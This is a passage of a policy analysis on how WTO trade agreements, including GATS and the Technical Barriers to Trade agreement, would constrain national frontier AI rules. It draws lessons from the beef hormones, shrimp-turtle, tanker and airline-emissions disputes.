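The WTO agreement under which the EU lost the beef case does not apply to AI services, because it covers food safety and animal and plant health. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, so it could apply to rules for a car, toy or medical device that contains AI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably covers access to a model over the internet, though the WTO has not ruled on how it applies to frontier models.

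The GATS generally requires a country to treat suppliers from all other members equally. The duty to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones applies only to the services a country has listed, subject to any conditions it attached. Many countries listed computer services in the 1990s, and their trading partners could argue that these include AI. A country can defend a rule as necessary to protect human life or public order, or invoke its essential security interests. Unlike the food-safety agreement, the GATS does not generally require a country to base a rule on a risk assessment.

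The EU requires yearly inspections of certain passenger ships that run regular services to its ports. Ringbom thinks that a rule framed as a licence to provide a service is more exposed to a GATS challenge than one about a ship's right to enter port. AI rules mostly govern the supply of a service, so they would be least exposed if they applied equally to domestic and foreign developers.

An incident-reporting duty that covered both domestic and foreign developers would be easy to defend. A requirement to use only domestic evaluators would be harder to defend, because a complainant could argue that qualified foreign evaluators would do the job just as well. Rules based on computing thresholds apply mostly to American and Chinese companies, since they train most of the largest models. A complainant might call that discrimination, but a government could answer that the threshold is based on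 the danger, not the developer's nationality.

The beef case still suggests that a government should prepare evidence for the particular rule it wants. Evidence that AI is dangerous in general may not be enough, just as evidence that hormones could cause cancer did not justify banning the meat. A government that required tests for cyberattack capability could point to the models that broke into other organisations in 2026. Banning all training above some amount of computing power would be harder to justify, unless the government could show why tests and safeguards were not enough.

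Negotiating first also helps a country defend a stricter rule of its own. Ringbom notes that earlier efforts to agree on a global rule can affect whether a unilateral one is lawful, and cites a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp imports, which were meant to protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The United States lost in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. It won in 2001 after trying in good faith to reach a wider agreement and making its requirements more flexible. The talks behind the leaders' appeal and the Paris Call could similarly help countries defend stricter AI rules.

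A voluntary AI standard could acquire legal weight, as the Codex standards did. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires governments to base their rules for goods on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If countries agreed on a standard for testing AI in medical devices, a country that wanted a tougher test might have to explain why the agreed standard was not enough. A savings clause in the AI standard would help that country's case, though it would not bind the WTO.

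These legal limits matter less than they once did. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges. A government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear, unless both sides have agreed on another procedure. This makes a strict AI rule harder to overturn, but it also weakens the check on retaliation. Arbitrators in the beef case cut the American claim by more than two-fifths, but the United States alone would set the size of the fees it threatened in 2025 over Europe's digital rules.

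If governments did follow the WTO's method, retaliation would depend on how much trade a rule prevented. The hypothetical developer that earned €2 billion a year in the EU would lose about €15 million from a four-week delay. Excluding its models altogether could justify more than a hundred times as much retaliation as the delay.

### Why the three disputes ended differently

| | Tankers | Airlines | Beef |
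|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Few shipowners could avoid American and European ports | Airlines needed European airports, but the United States and China could retaliate | Ranchers could sell elsewhere, and the United States could tax other European goods |
| Who bore the cost | Owners of old tankers and their customers | Airlines and passengers, had the EU not suspended the rule | North American ranchers, then unrelated European exporters |
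| Scientific support | Strong engineering evidence | Strong evidence on warming; the dispute was over who could charge | No adequate risk assessment in 1998 |
| Treatment of foreign firms | Same rule for every flag | Same rule for every airline on a route | Same rule for European and imported meat |
| Forum able to raise the minimum | The IMO, with automatic amendments | ICAO, which took until 2016 and agreed on less | Codex, which had already judged the hormones safe |
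| Baseline afterwards | Stricter in 1992, 2001 and 2003 | A new but weak global scheme | Unchanged |

Equal treatment of foreign firms cannot explain the different outcomes, because all three rules formally applied to domestic firms too. Good science was not enough to prevent retaliation. China held up aircraft orders even though the evidence that aircraft warm the climate was far stronger than the EU's case against hormones.

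The EU had a large market in all three disputes, which helped but was not enough on its own. Many tankers sailed under the flags of countries such as Panama, Liberia and Malta, which could do little to retaliate against the United States or Europe. The airlines and ranchers had powerful governments behind them, as frontier developers do.

It also mattered whether companies could confine compliance to one market. An owner who built a double-hulled tanker for American trade also protected the other coasts it visited. Ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and keep using hormones on the rest, and airlines could buy emissions allowances only for European routes. A safeguard built into a model's weights is more like a double hull, while a filter that applies only to European users is more like a hormone-free herd raised for Europe.

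The IMO could turn a national rule into a worldwide one within a few years because it already had a binding treaty and a quick way to amend it. Codex could also raise its standard, but most of its voting members had concluded there was no reason to. Frontier AI has no equivalent of either body. If Canada or the EU adopted a better testing rule, it could propose the rule to the G20 or the United Nations, but neither has a treaty on frontier models to amend.
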